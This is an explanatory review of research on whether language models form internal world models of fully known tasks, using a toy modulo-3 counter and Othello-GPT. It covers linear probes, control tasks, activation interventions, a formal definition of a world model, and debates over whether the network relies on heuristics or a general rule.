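# Do language models' internal representations match the true structure of tasks whose rules are fully known?

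## What is being asked, and how a known task lets it be tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. During training, the network predicts how existing text continues, and the training procedure compares each prediction with the actual continuation and slightly adjusts the network's settings to make similar errors less likely. The procedure does not specify what the text is about, and researchers disagree about what a network learns beyond patterns of words.

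One view is that a language model only counts words on an enormous scale and has no grasp of the facts behind them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe and dispute this view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The opposing view is that learning to predict accurately leads a network to form a *world model*, an internal representation of the situations behind the text, which the network uses to produce its outputs. Some writers, such as Gupta and Pruthi (2026) in *Beyond World Models*, use the term for representations that also capture causes and make it possible to predict consequences. A network with a world model in this sense represents the rules of the world as well as its current situation. Evidence that a network tracks the situation does not show that it also represents the rules.

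The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the true situation behind a newspaper article. The same problem arises even for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The world behind its data is people drawing with pen and paper, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* is probably impossible to describe mathematically. So researchers have turned to tasks whose logic is completely known, such as board games, street maps, Sudoku and arithmetic, and compared the network's internal representations with the task's true structure.

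### How a transformer predicts the next token

The example here is an invented task small enough to check by hand. A counter starts at 0 and can show 0, 1 or 2. The symbol "+1" moves it forward one step and "+2" moves it forward two, returning to 0 after 2 (it counts modulo 3). The symbol "=" must be followed by the current count. So the string "+1 +2 +2 =" must continue with "2", because 1 + 2 + 2 is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

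Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words; "statistical", for instance, may become "stat" and "istical". Here each symbol is a token. Most current language models are *transformers*, and a transformer begins by replacing every token with a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions in the string to the current one, and a part known as a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, write a layer like this, leaving out some rescaling:

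h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector halfway through that layer, after the attention part has added its output. Each layer only adds to the vector, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

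A network's *activations* are all the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They are computed anew for each input, whereas the network's *weights* are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. So if the network keeps track of the counter, the count must be in its activations.

A network that always answers correctly might not keep a running count. A transformer could update a count at each "+1" and "+2", or it could compute the sum from all the earlier tokens only when it reaches the "=". It could also have memorised the answer to every string in its training data. All three methods would give the same answers on those strings.

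A known task helps because a researcher can compute its *state*, which is everything about its present situation that determines what can follow. For the counter, the state is the count. One line of arithmetic gives the correct count for any string, so a researcher can label as many activations as an experiment needs, without human annotators or labelling errors. The same arithmetic gives the right answer for situations that never occurred, such as what should follow if the count had been 0 instead of 1. These correct states, rules and answers are the *ground truth*. However, the arithmetic does not determine the form in which a network would store the state, which causes problems.

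### Four claims about one counter

The statement "the network has a model of the counter" can mean at least four things, and people often run them together:

1. **The state can be read out.** Some simple function of the activations returns the true count.
2. **The network uses it.** If the count held in the activations were different, the output would differ to match.
3. **Equal states are treated alike.** "+1 +1" and "+2" both leave the counter at 2, so whatever comes next, the network should continue both strings in the same way.
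4. **The outputs come from a general rule**, one that covers the whole task, and not from stored cases or from *heuristics*, narrow rules that give right answers in some situations only.

A network can have an accurate internal state and still give a wrong answer. Imagine a network built by hand that reads strings of "+1" and "+2" tokens. It keeps a correct running count in one part of its activations and a record of the whole string in another. Its last layer uses only the record, which it looks up in a stored table of the 62 possible strings of one to five tokens (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). The count can be read out of the activations perfectly, but it plays no role in the answers. The table has no entry for a string of six tokens, so the answer is a guess, even though the activations still contain the correct count. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026)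 reports something similar in real models, which form representations of a space from the text in front of them but then have difficulty using them.

Without the running count, the table alone still gives the correct answer for every string of up to five tokens. Strings that lead to the same count also still get the same continuations, as long as the total length stays within five tokens. The third claim therefore holds over that range, even though there is no rule and no count to read or use.

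A different network keeps a running count and usually bases its outputs on it, but it always outputs "2" after three "+2" tokens in a row. The strings "+1" and "+2 +2" both bring the count to 1, and the network outputs "1" after either. Adding "+2" to either string brings the count to 0, but the network outputs "0" for the first and "2" for the second, so it doesn't always treat equal states alike. A *same-state test* checks that two histories leading to the same state receive the same continuations. It has to look further ahead than the next token, because comparing only the immediate outputs would have missed this error.

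The last network keeps two tallies, a for the number of "+1" tokens and b for the number of "+2" tokens. When "=" arrives, it computes the remainder of a + 2b on division by 3. This rule is correct for strings of any length, assuming the network can store large tallies exactly. But the network doesn't hold the count before that final computation, so a search for the count in its earlier activations will do poorly if the search allows only linear functions. The fourth claim holds, but the first appears to fail because the researcher looked for the wrong quantity.

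The four claims are not fully independent. A network that applies the correct rule to every string will treat equal states alike, but treating equal states alike doesn't imply that it applies the correct rule. Most of the confusion comes from inferring a stronger claim from a weaker one without evidence, such as concluding that a network uses information because we can read it from the network, or that it has learned a general rule because it gives good answers.

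### Reading the state, and changing it

The usual tool for the first claim is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. The network itself stays frozen. For a fact with a few possible values, the probe is

ŷ = softmax(Ph + b)

where h is the activation vector at some layer and position, P is a matrix with one row for each possible value, b is a list of offsets, and ŷ is the resulting set of probabilities. Training finds the P and b that best match the ground truth, and the researcher then scores the probe on strings that it was not trained on.

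Suppose two of the counter network's activations hold the count as a point on a circle, with (1, 0) for 0, (−0.5, 0.87) for 1 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 2. A probe whose three rows are these same points, with all offsets at zero, produces the scores −0.5, 1 and −0.5 when the count is 1. The right answer gets the highest score, as it does for the other two counts. If the activations instead hold the tallies a and b, no choice of P works, because a linear classifier gives each label a single unbroken region. The count runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 as a goes up, so a region that contains a = 0 and a = 3 would also contain a = 1 and a = 2, which have different counts. A probe for a and b themselves would succeed. Barez and colleagues include both "the probe failed, so the property is absent" and "the probe succeeded, so the model uses it" among the inferences that probing does not support.

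To test whether a network uses a fact encoded in its activations, a researcher needs an *intervention*, which means editing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as the edited fact implies. When the circle network reads "+1 +2 =", its count after the first token is 1, represented by (−0.5, 0.87). The researcher can replace this with (1, 0), which represents a count of 0, and let the run continue. The unedited answer is "0". If the network works from this count, the edited answer should be "2". A network that takes its answers from a table will still give "0".

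Some interventions remove information and put nothing in its place. If a probe for a yes-or-no fact reads along the direction w, then

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the same activation vector with its component along w taken out, and the researcher checks whether performance suffers. A common alternative is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another, so that the new values are at least ones that the network produces naturally. Barez and colleagues note a weakness of the removal method in each direction. An unchanged output does not prove that the fact was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the answer. And a changed output may be the result of damage to something else that happened to lie along the same direction. A comparison with a random edit of the same size helps with the latter problem.

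In a transformer, editing one position at one layer leaves the original tokens at all the other positions, and later layers can use them to restore the old state. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers write to and read from. A single edit may therefore have only a weak effect even if the network uses the edited representation. The first experiments on the board game Othello got stronger results by repeating the edit at several layers.

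### What a probe would find anyway

A probe is a small learning system, so it may have learned the task on its own. Its accuracy means little without a *control*, a comparison that shows the result of the same test when the structure in question is missing.

One control is to probe the raw input. A string of exactly two moves contains zero, one or two "+2" tokens, which give counts of 2, 0 and 1 respectively, so a linear probe can read the count directly from the tokens, without a network. This fails with three moves, because strings with zero or three "+2" tokens both give a count of 0, while strings with one or two do not. If an experiment used only two-move strings, a probe would therefore find the count in any network that preserves its input, whether or not the network computes it.

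Another control is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network mixes its input into many arbitrary combinations, from which a probe can sometimes recover the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for the part of speech of each word. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained version of the network given the same word vectors.

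Hewitt and Liang introduced the *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The tags are meaningless, so the probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Because it learned the random tags so well, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about what ELMo contains. Selectivity also separates ELMo's second layer from the untrained network, which had nearly matched it in accuracy. The second layer's selectivity was 31.4 and the untrained version's was 20.6, which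 suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when it read the trained network.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to using control tasks for this. A word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the task may be a rather trivial exercise that rewards memorising and does not resemble language. The objection seems right about language, and it suggests more generally that control labels should imitate whatever shortcut is available in the task being studied.

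In the counter task, one such shortcut is position. The count is never 0 after one token, but it is 0 half of the time after two random tokens. A probe could therefore beat the one-in-three score of blind guessing even if the activations held only the position in the string. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in large models. Its probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed, and success is more common for states from early positions. One of its controls gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position cannot help a probe tell them apart. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and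 1 is perfect.

### A definition that looks inside the network

Li and colleagues combined these practices into a formal definition. They start from a world W. An observation function α turns the world into input data X, and the network is a function f from X to outputs Y. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into f₁, which runs from the input to the activations Z at the cut, and f₂, which runs from Z to the output. The activations Z contain a world model M if there are two functions, φ₁ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

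φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circle means "applied after", so the right-hand side reads from right to left. For the counter, W is the counter together with the moves it has made, α converts those moves to tokens, f₁ is the network up to the chosen layer, and g is the probe. M is the set of possible counts, written as vectors, and φ₁ is the arithmetic that gives the true count. The equation holds if calculating the count directly from W gives the same result as converting the moves to tokens, running the network on them and probing its activations.

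As it stands, the condition can be met trivially, because anyone could pick an arbitrary g and define φ₁ as the result. So φ₁ and g must each belong to a class of simple functions fixed in advance. For example, g might be restricted to linear functions and φ₁ to functions that a person can understand. The restriction on g matters in practice because, according to a result cited by Barez and colleagues, a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model.

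Three further conditions exclude cases that satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons.

A world model is **learned** if no equally simple function reads M directly from the input X. The two-move strings fail this condition. In a less artificial example from Li and colleagues, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. Finding geography in a language model with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the network produced that linear form, since it may already be present in the text.

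It is **emergent** if no equally simple function computes M from the output Y. At the "=" in the toy task, the network must print the count next, so it will already contain the count, and finding it there doesn't make it emergent. One token earlier, the network only has to predict whether "+1", "+2" or "=" comes next. In random strings, that has nothing to do with the count, so a count found at this point would be emergent.

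It is **causal** if it determines some aspect A of the network's output. Formally, if h extracts A from the output, then h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂ from M to A. Their example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at 0 or 1 during text generation produced negative or positive reviews. The neuron controlled the tone but not the exact characters. If M determines the entire output, the model is *causally complete*, which the authors expect only in small synthetic tasks.

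The causal condition can hold on every real input even if the network never uses the count. This happens in the network with a running count that its last layer ignores. On all 62 strings, the table gives the right answer and the probe reads the right count, so the answer matches the count and the equation holds. The two sides differ only when somebody edits the count and leaves the record of the string unchanged. Testing the condition therefore requires interventions, and Li and colleagues recommend testing it on activations outside the set that real inputs produce.

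The definition covers only the representation of states and leaves the effect of actions on states to future work, so a network could satisfy every condition and still have no general rule for getting from one state to the next. The equations are also expected to hold only approximately in real networks, so a network that fits them could still be using a mixture of world model and heuristics. Of the four claims, the definition makes the first two precise and adds some protection against trivial successes, but the third and fourth need other evidence.

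Other researchers, including Keyon Vafa and colleagues, judge a world model by the network's outputs. Li and colleagues reject this as a definition because a lookup table could satisfy it. A simple program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by finding the sequence of moves in a stored list, but calling that list a model of the game would be unhelpful. The example is convincing for tic-tac-toe but somewhat less so for larger tasks. A table for the counter needs 62 entries for strings of up to five moves and more than two million for strings of up to twenty. If a network with a few thousand weights answers new twenty-move strings correctly, its outputs are enough to show that it isn't a table of that kind. They can't show which compact method it uses, because the running count and the two tallies always give the same answer.

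Philosophers studying mental representation reached a similar position. An old idea is that a structure in the head represents something, as a map represents a territory, because its internal relations mirror those of the thing represented. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argued that such a match counts only if the system uses it, because matches of this kind are everywhere. In one of Shea's examples, slight differences in the colour of neurons might happen to match some relation in a person's surroundings, but they represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to colour.

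Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the criterion to language models and divides it into two requirements. First, later processing must causally depend on the internal structure, which is close to the second of the four claims. Second, success at the task must depend on how well the structure matches what it supposedly represents. One could test the latter in the counter by gradually distorting the arrangement of the three points and checking whether accuracy falls as the distortion increases.

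Williams also warns that an apparent match with the world may be a by-product of matching the statistics of text, which partly mirror the world. This is a serious alternative explanation for colours or cities, but less so for a fully specified task. Two strings that require the same answers under every possible continuation are, by the definition of a state, in the same state, so a network that had captured the text statistics exactly would also have captured the count. The alternative explanation applies only where the training strings are an incomplete or unbalanced sample of what the rules allow, and a researcher who knows the rules can generate the missing strings and test the network on them.

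## Othello: a board inferred from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. Players move by placing a disc on an empty square. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Lines can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and every trapped disc changes colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

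The written record of a game is a list of squares. It leaves out colours and captures, although one move can turn over discs on the far side of the board and some squares change colour many times. The state is the colour of every disc plus whose turn it is, and a person or a short program can work it out by replaying the recorded moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can move to. The token vectors started out random, so they contained no information about the board's layout, such as C4 being next to B4. The network was trained only to predict the next move.

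The team trained a separate network on each of two collections of games. The championship collection has about 140,000 games by people who were presumably trying to win. The synthetic training set has 20 million games of random legal moves. Because random moves follow no strategy, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so a network trained on these games has nothing to learn except which moves are legal.

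On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time when it was trained on synthetic games, 5.17 per cent when it was trained on championship games, and 93.29 per cent when it was untrained. To check whether the network had simply memorised its games, Li and colleagues removed every training game that opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't have been relying on memorised sequences. The test is weaker evidence that the network learned a general rule, because the withheld games contain the same squares as the others and mostly the same short lines of discs. A network that had learned many separate rules about particular lines would also have passed.

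### Reading and editing the board

A probe for the board has to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20 per cent at every layer, compared with 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7 per cent on the network trained on synthetic games and 9.4 per cent on the one trained on championship games, but they still got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained copy. The hidden layer alone evidently could not compute the board from whatever an untrained network preserves of the moves.

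Part of every score is easy to achieve, because detecting whether a square is occupied is easier than determining the colour of its disc. Apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied exactly when its token has already appeared, and a linear function of the moves can detect that.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square, and changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour there. They did this by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, applied here to the activations x:

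x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the board the experimenter wants, L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers repeated the edit at successive layers because, in one of their examples, the next layer restored the disc's old colour. Starting too early damaged layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting too late left too little computation for the change to take effect.

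If the edited board has N legal moves, the score takes the network's N highest-ranked moves and counts the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 edits to boards that could arise in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for predictions from the unedited run. Over another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, the average was 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network could not have memorized replies to unreachable boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence for the second of the four claims, that the network uses the state it represents. Because the experimenter supplies the board, the result covers only the step from board to moves. It doesn't show how the network normally gets the board from the list of moves.

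Repeating the edit square by square showed which squares a prediction depended on. In the network trained on synthetic games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal, but many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as expected when players are trying to win. Same-state tests, discussed with the Manhattan taxi routes, also give very different results for the two networks.

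### Black or white, mine or yours

The failure of linear probes was puzzling because a transformer's layers mostly multiply vectors by matrices. They can easily use a fact stored along a direction in the activations, but would have more difficulty using one stored nonlinearly. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes two possible explanations. The network might store the board nonlinearly, or the nonlinear probe might be computing the colours from simpler facts that the network stores linearly. By Nanda's account, Wattenberg expected the first explanation, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted the second.

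The clue came from a single *neuron*, a unit inside an MLP that computes one number. On odd moves it was active when one particular square was white and another was black. On even moves it was active when the same two squares had the opposite colours. The network predicts moves for both players, and in both cases the neuron was active when the first square held the opponent's disc and the second held a disc belonging to the player about to move.

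Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to label each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Accuracy started at 90.9 per cent and reached 99.6 per cent in the later layers. Linear probes that labelled squares as black, white or empty never got above 75 per cent on the same network.

One square in a short game shows why the question matters so much. At the start, black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which captures D5, and white replies with C6, which captures it back. The disc on E5 stays black throughout. Let v be +1 if the E5 disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

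| Position | To move | Colour of E5 | Owner of E5 | v | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | black | black | mine | +1 | +1 |
| After C5 | white | black | yours | −1 | −1 |
| After C6 | black | black | mine | +1 | +1 |

If the network stores v, a probe for "mine" can read it directly. A probe for "black" can't, because v changes sign at every move while the disc's colour stays the same. Giving a linear probe t as well doesn't help. Its score is w₁v + w₂t + b. A black disc gives (v, t) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc gives (−1, 1) or (1, −1). For each colour, the two scores add up to 2b, so their average is b, and no choice of weights can put both black cases above both white ones. A probe with one hidden layer can separate the colours, since |v + t| is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe had learned a combination of this kind.

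By contrast, the disc on D5 goes from white to black and back to white, but in all three positions it belongs to the opponent of the player about to move.

As a control, Nanda and colleagues probed an untrained network and got 34 to 37 per cent accuracy. This is a weak baseline, because picking the most common label for each square at each move number gives 61.8 per cent. The contrast with the black-or-white probes is more informative, because the probes differ only in the labels they predict.

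Linear directions also make edits simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the experimenter adds a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the 0.12 from gradient descent, and erasing a disc by the same method left 0.02. The simple edit is more convincing because its direction is fixed in advance, whereas gradient descent can change activations in many ways that happen to satisfy the probe.

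The network might still hold a second copy of the board that the probe misses. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this at layer 5, counting from 0. For each square, they removed the directions that the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 per cent to 33 per cent, the level of random guessing among three labels. So there seems to be no other linear copy at that layer, although the test would have missed a nonlinear one.

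The network does not always seem to need the whole board. For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were right with the first layer at which the legal moves were right. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, more often towards the end of the game, even when the comparison included only the squares that made those moves legal. This is possibly because few empty squares remain late in the game and most of them are legal, so a cruder method may be good enough. The board still has an effect at this stage, since editing it after move 30 left only 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of computing its answer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu likewise found that the network used its board only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

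### Sixty moves and eight layers

A person who replays a game updates the board up to 60 times, and each update depends on the one before. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe could read the board from a network with just one. These networks must therefore compute the board in some way other than replaying the game move by move.

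The network can't use the earlier positions in the list to carry out the replay either. If it finishes its board at layer 5, attention at that layer can only fetch what earlier positions held before layer 5, when their boards were still unfinished. The finished boards become available one layer later, when the current board should already be finished. A reader made this point in a reply to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed attempt to explain where the board comes from.

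The network can easily find the empty squares because its first attention layer passes on the list of squares already played. Nanda and colleagues found that after this layer, a probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Lin and colleagues propose that the network works out the colours by adding up many rules, each about a small part of the board. In their main example, a single neuron in the second layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if A4 was the last move and neither B4 nor C4 is empty.

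The rule is reasonable but fallible. The player who just moved to A4 is now the opponent, that move must have captured at least one piece, and the row leading inwards from A4 is one of the few places the captured pieces could be. But the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and the network then takes a few more layers to reach the right colour. Probe readings for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, which is consistent with fallible rules correcting one another.

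This is one rule, and there would have to be many more. It comes from *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that began with one square at one move of one game and left open whether the rest of the board works the same way.

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, examined what the attention layers contribute. Each attention layer consists of several *heads*, which independently fetch information from earlier positions in the move list. Most heads in Othello-GPT look mainly at the moves of either the player about to move or the opponent. Maar suggests that they copy each square's colour from the network's partly finished boards at those moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc on that square. In one example, the network represented D3 as white at move 18, although black had captured it at move 16.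 At move 19 the heads used the earlier capture to correct the colour. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8 per cent of occupied squares, so it is at best a rough approximation.

The copied colours are slightly out of date, so the network still has to flip the discs that the latest move captured. It does represent those captures. Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs had just changed colour, and when they removed that information for one disc, the predicted moves largely followed the altered board. Maar looked for neurons that compute the captures, each handling a particular direction, end square and number of discs. The test kept only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move and replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average. This worked no better than replacing the activations of all neurons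 with their averages, except in later layers, where many neurons were left in place. Maar regards the result as mild evidence against the account by Lin and colleagues, and adds that the experiment covered only one family of rules and might contain a bug.

### From the board to the legal moves

Neurons with readable rules are much easier to find in the later step, where the model computes the legal moves from the board. A move to the empty corner A1 is legal if B1 holds an opponent's disc and C1 holds the player's, or if B1 and C1 hold the opponent's discs and D1 holds the player's, and so on along the row. The corner has six such patterns in each of three directions, or 18 in total, and the whole board has 1,036.

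Lin and colleagues searched layers 4 to 6 for neurons that are active when any of a group of these patterns is present. All the patterns in a group make the same move legal. They scored each neuron with the F1 score, which is 1 if the neuron is active in every such case and in no others. For 75.2 per cent of the patterns they found a neuron scoring above 0.99, and for 90.6 per cent one scoring above 0.9.

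Switching off these neurons had a small effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5 per cent on average and raised that of other moves by 0.03 per cent. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the associated move by 15 per cent. Lin and colleagues think the neurons in that layer reduce the probabilities of legal moves so that all of them end up about equally likely, as they should be for a model trained on random games.

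Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees. Each tree predicts how active a neuron will be by following a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

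They also checked whether individual neurons do what their trees describe. For each square they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one on a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons for just one of them. On average, the move lost 0.057 of its probability in positions where only that pattern was present, and 0.031 where only the other was present. The paper's main reported result is a five- to tenfold difference, but it uses a stricter measure and leaves out the 12 squares next to the centre. On that measure, the move fell below 1 per cent of its original probability in 7.7 per cent of cases with the targeted pattern and 0.76 per cent of cases with the other. The neurons clearly contribute in the way the trees describe, but in most positions the model still predicts the move without them, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis misses other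 mechanisms.

The trees also don't show how the model infers the board from the moves, because they receive the true board as input. The evidence for local rules is therefore good for the step from board to moves but weak for the step from moves to board. For that step, it rests mainly on the A4 example, and Maar's test failed.

### Can a long list of local rules be a general rule?

Lin and colleagues say they can't exclude a single compact algorithm working alongside the local rules, but their best guess is that the network has only "a bag of independent heuristics". The A4 rule is a heuristic in the strict sense because it is sometimes wrong, but the patterns for legal moves are never wrong. Joined with "or", all 1,036 patterns make up the complete rule for legal moves on an eight-by-eight board. A network with an accurate neuron for every pattern would therefore have a long but correct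 and complete version of that rule.

One reply to Lin and colleagues compares the network to an electronic circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps. A person adding by hand carries digits one column at a time from right to left, but the circuit works out all the carries at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. The condition for a legal move in Othello has the same form, with one of the player's own discs at the far end of a line and opposing discs on every square in between. The circuit adds exactly, although someone inspecting its parts one at a time would see only small local checks.

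The reply goes on to suggest that a set of local checks amounts to an algorithm if a short description could generate the whole set. For Othello, this might be "do this for every square and every direction". The A4 rule does poorly by this standard, since Lin and colleagues did not find the same rule shifted to other parts of the board. Another reply questions how much a shared rule would save, because the network would still have to apply it separately at every square, which might take no fewer resources than having separate neurons for each.

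The criterion seems right, and it suggests a test on a larger board, where a short description would produce the extra checks and a fixed list would not. Othello-GPT can't be tested this way because it has no tokens for the extra squares. On the ordinary board, its rare mistakes are probably the best place to look. Lin and colleagues suggest these may come from unusual positions that the local rules handle badly. For now, the fourth claim, that the outputs come from a general rule, holds in the limited sense that the network's method covers nearly all positions on this one board, though the method does not look much like the few lines of rules at the start of this section.

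The internal board can be accurate even if the model computes it with fallible rules, because enough of them can correct one another to produce the right colours. The edits show that later layers use the board, however it was computed.

### Other networks and other rules

Most of these studies examined the same network, so their results may be peculiar to it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on all the synthetic games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With only 2,000 games, the models trained from scratch chose illegal moves 36 to 74 per cent of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often raised the error rate. On the championship games, GPT-2's error rate was 5.6 per cent when it was trained from scratch and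 13.6 per cent when it had first been trained on text.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves at a time, and the error rates on the full synthetic data rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. They attribute this to the difficulty of thinking ahead. That explanation is hard to accept for random games, because a legal first move leads to another ordinary position, where the model should again be wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The increase may have more to do with how the models produced the second move.

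Their main argument compares models with each other instead of using probes. They ran two models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to the other's. In one version, the procedure had no information about which activations belonged to the same position. They report accuracies of up to 99 per cent and consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. The result does show that very different models end up with similar activations. But the models received the same moves and had learned to predict the same legal replies, and those predictions take shape in the last layer. The activations there could match because both models predict the same next moves, regardless of whether or how they represent the board, so experiments that edit a model's internal board remain better evidence.

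In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato studied variants of Othello with different rules and found that transformers share internal representations across the variants. This suggests that the representation of the board is less specific to one set of rules than the neurons for legal moves seem to be.

### How the network breaks the rules

Othello-GPT's error rate of 0.01 per cent counts only the network's first choice of move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the network trained on synthetic data generate 1,000 whole games, drawing each move at random according to the network's own probabilities. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moving to an occupied square, moving to an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

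The cumulative probability that the network had made an illegal move reached 7.1 per cent by move 58. An illegal move occurred in 11.5 per cent of the games. The cumulative figure is lower partly because the calculation drops each game after its first illegal move. Over a whole game, 11.5 per cent is roughly one illegal move in 500, or 0.2 per cent, which is about twenty times the error rate of the network's first choices. The network gives each illegal move very little probability, but these probabilities add up over nearly 60 moves.

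Cao and colleagues also tested whether the internal board changes as the rules require. They took 1,000 positions in which one legal move would capture a certain disc and another would not, and compared the network's activations after each move. The probe's reading of the disc's owner differed by about 14 logits (raw scores before the softmax), a very large gap. This is more direct evidence about the rules than an accurate reading of a single position, because the earlier moves are identical and only the capture differs.

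They also tested whether the activations reveal that a move is illegal. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second detector used no examples of illegal moves. It compared how much the activations changed from one move to the next with the usual change at that stage of a legal game, and treated unusually small changes as evidence of an illegal move. Its AUROC was 0.68 overall, ranging from 0.60 for moves to occupied squares to 0.76 for moves that capture nothing.

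They then measured the same distance after passing the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents them as a combination of a few features out of several thousand. The best of eight types of autoencoder raised the AUROC to about 0.75. At its best threshold, the detector that used the original activations correctly flagged 66 per cent of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of legal ones.

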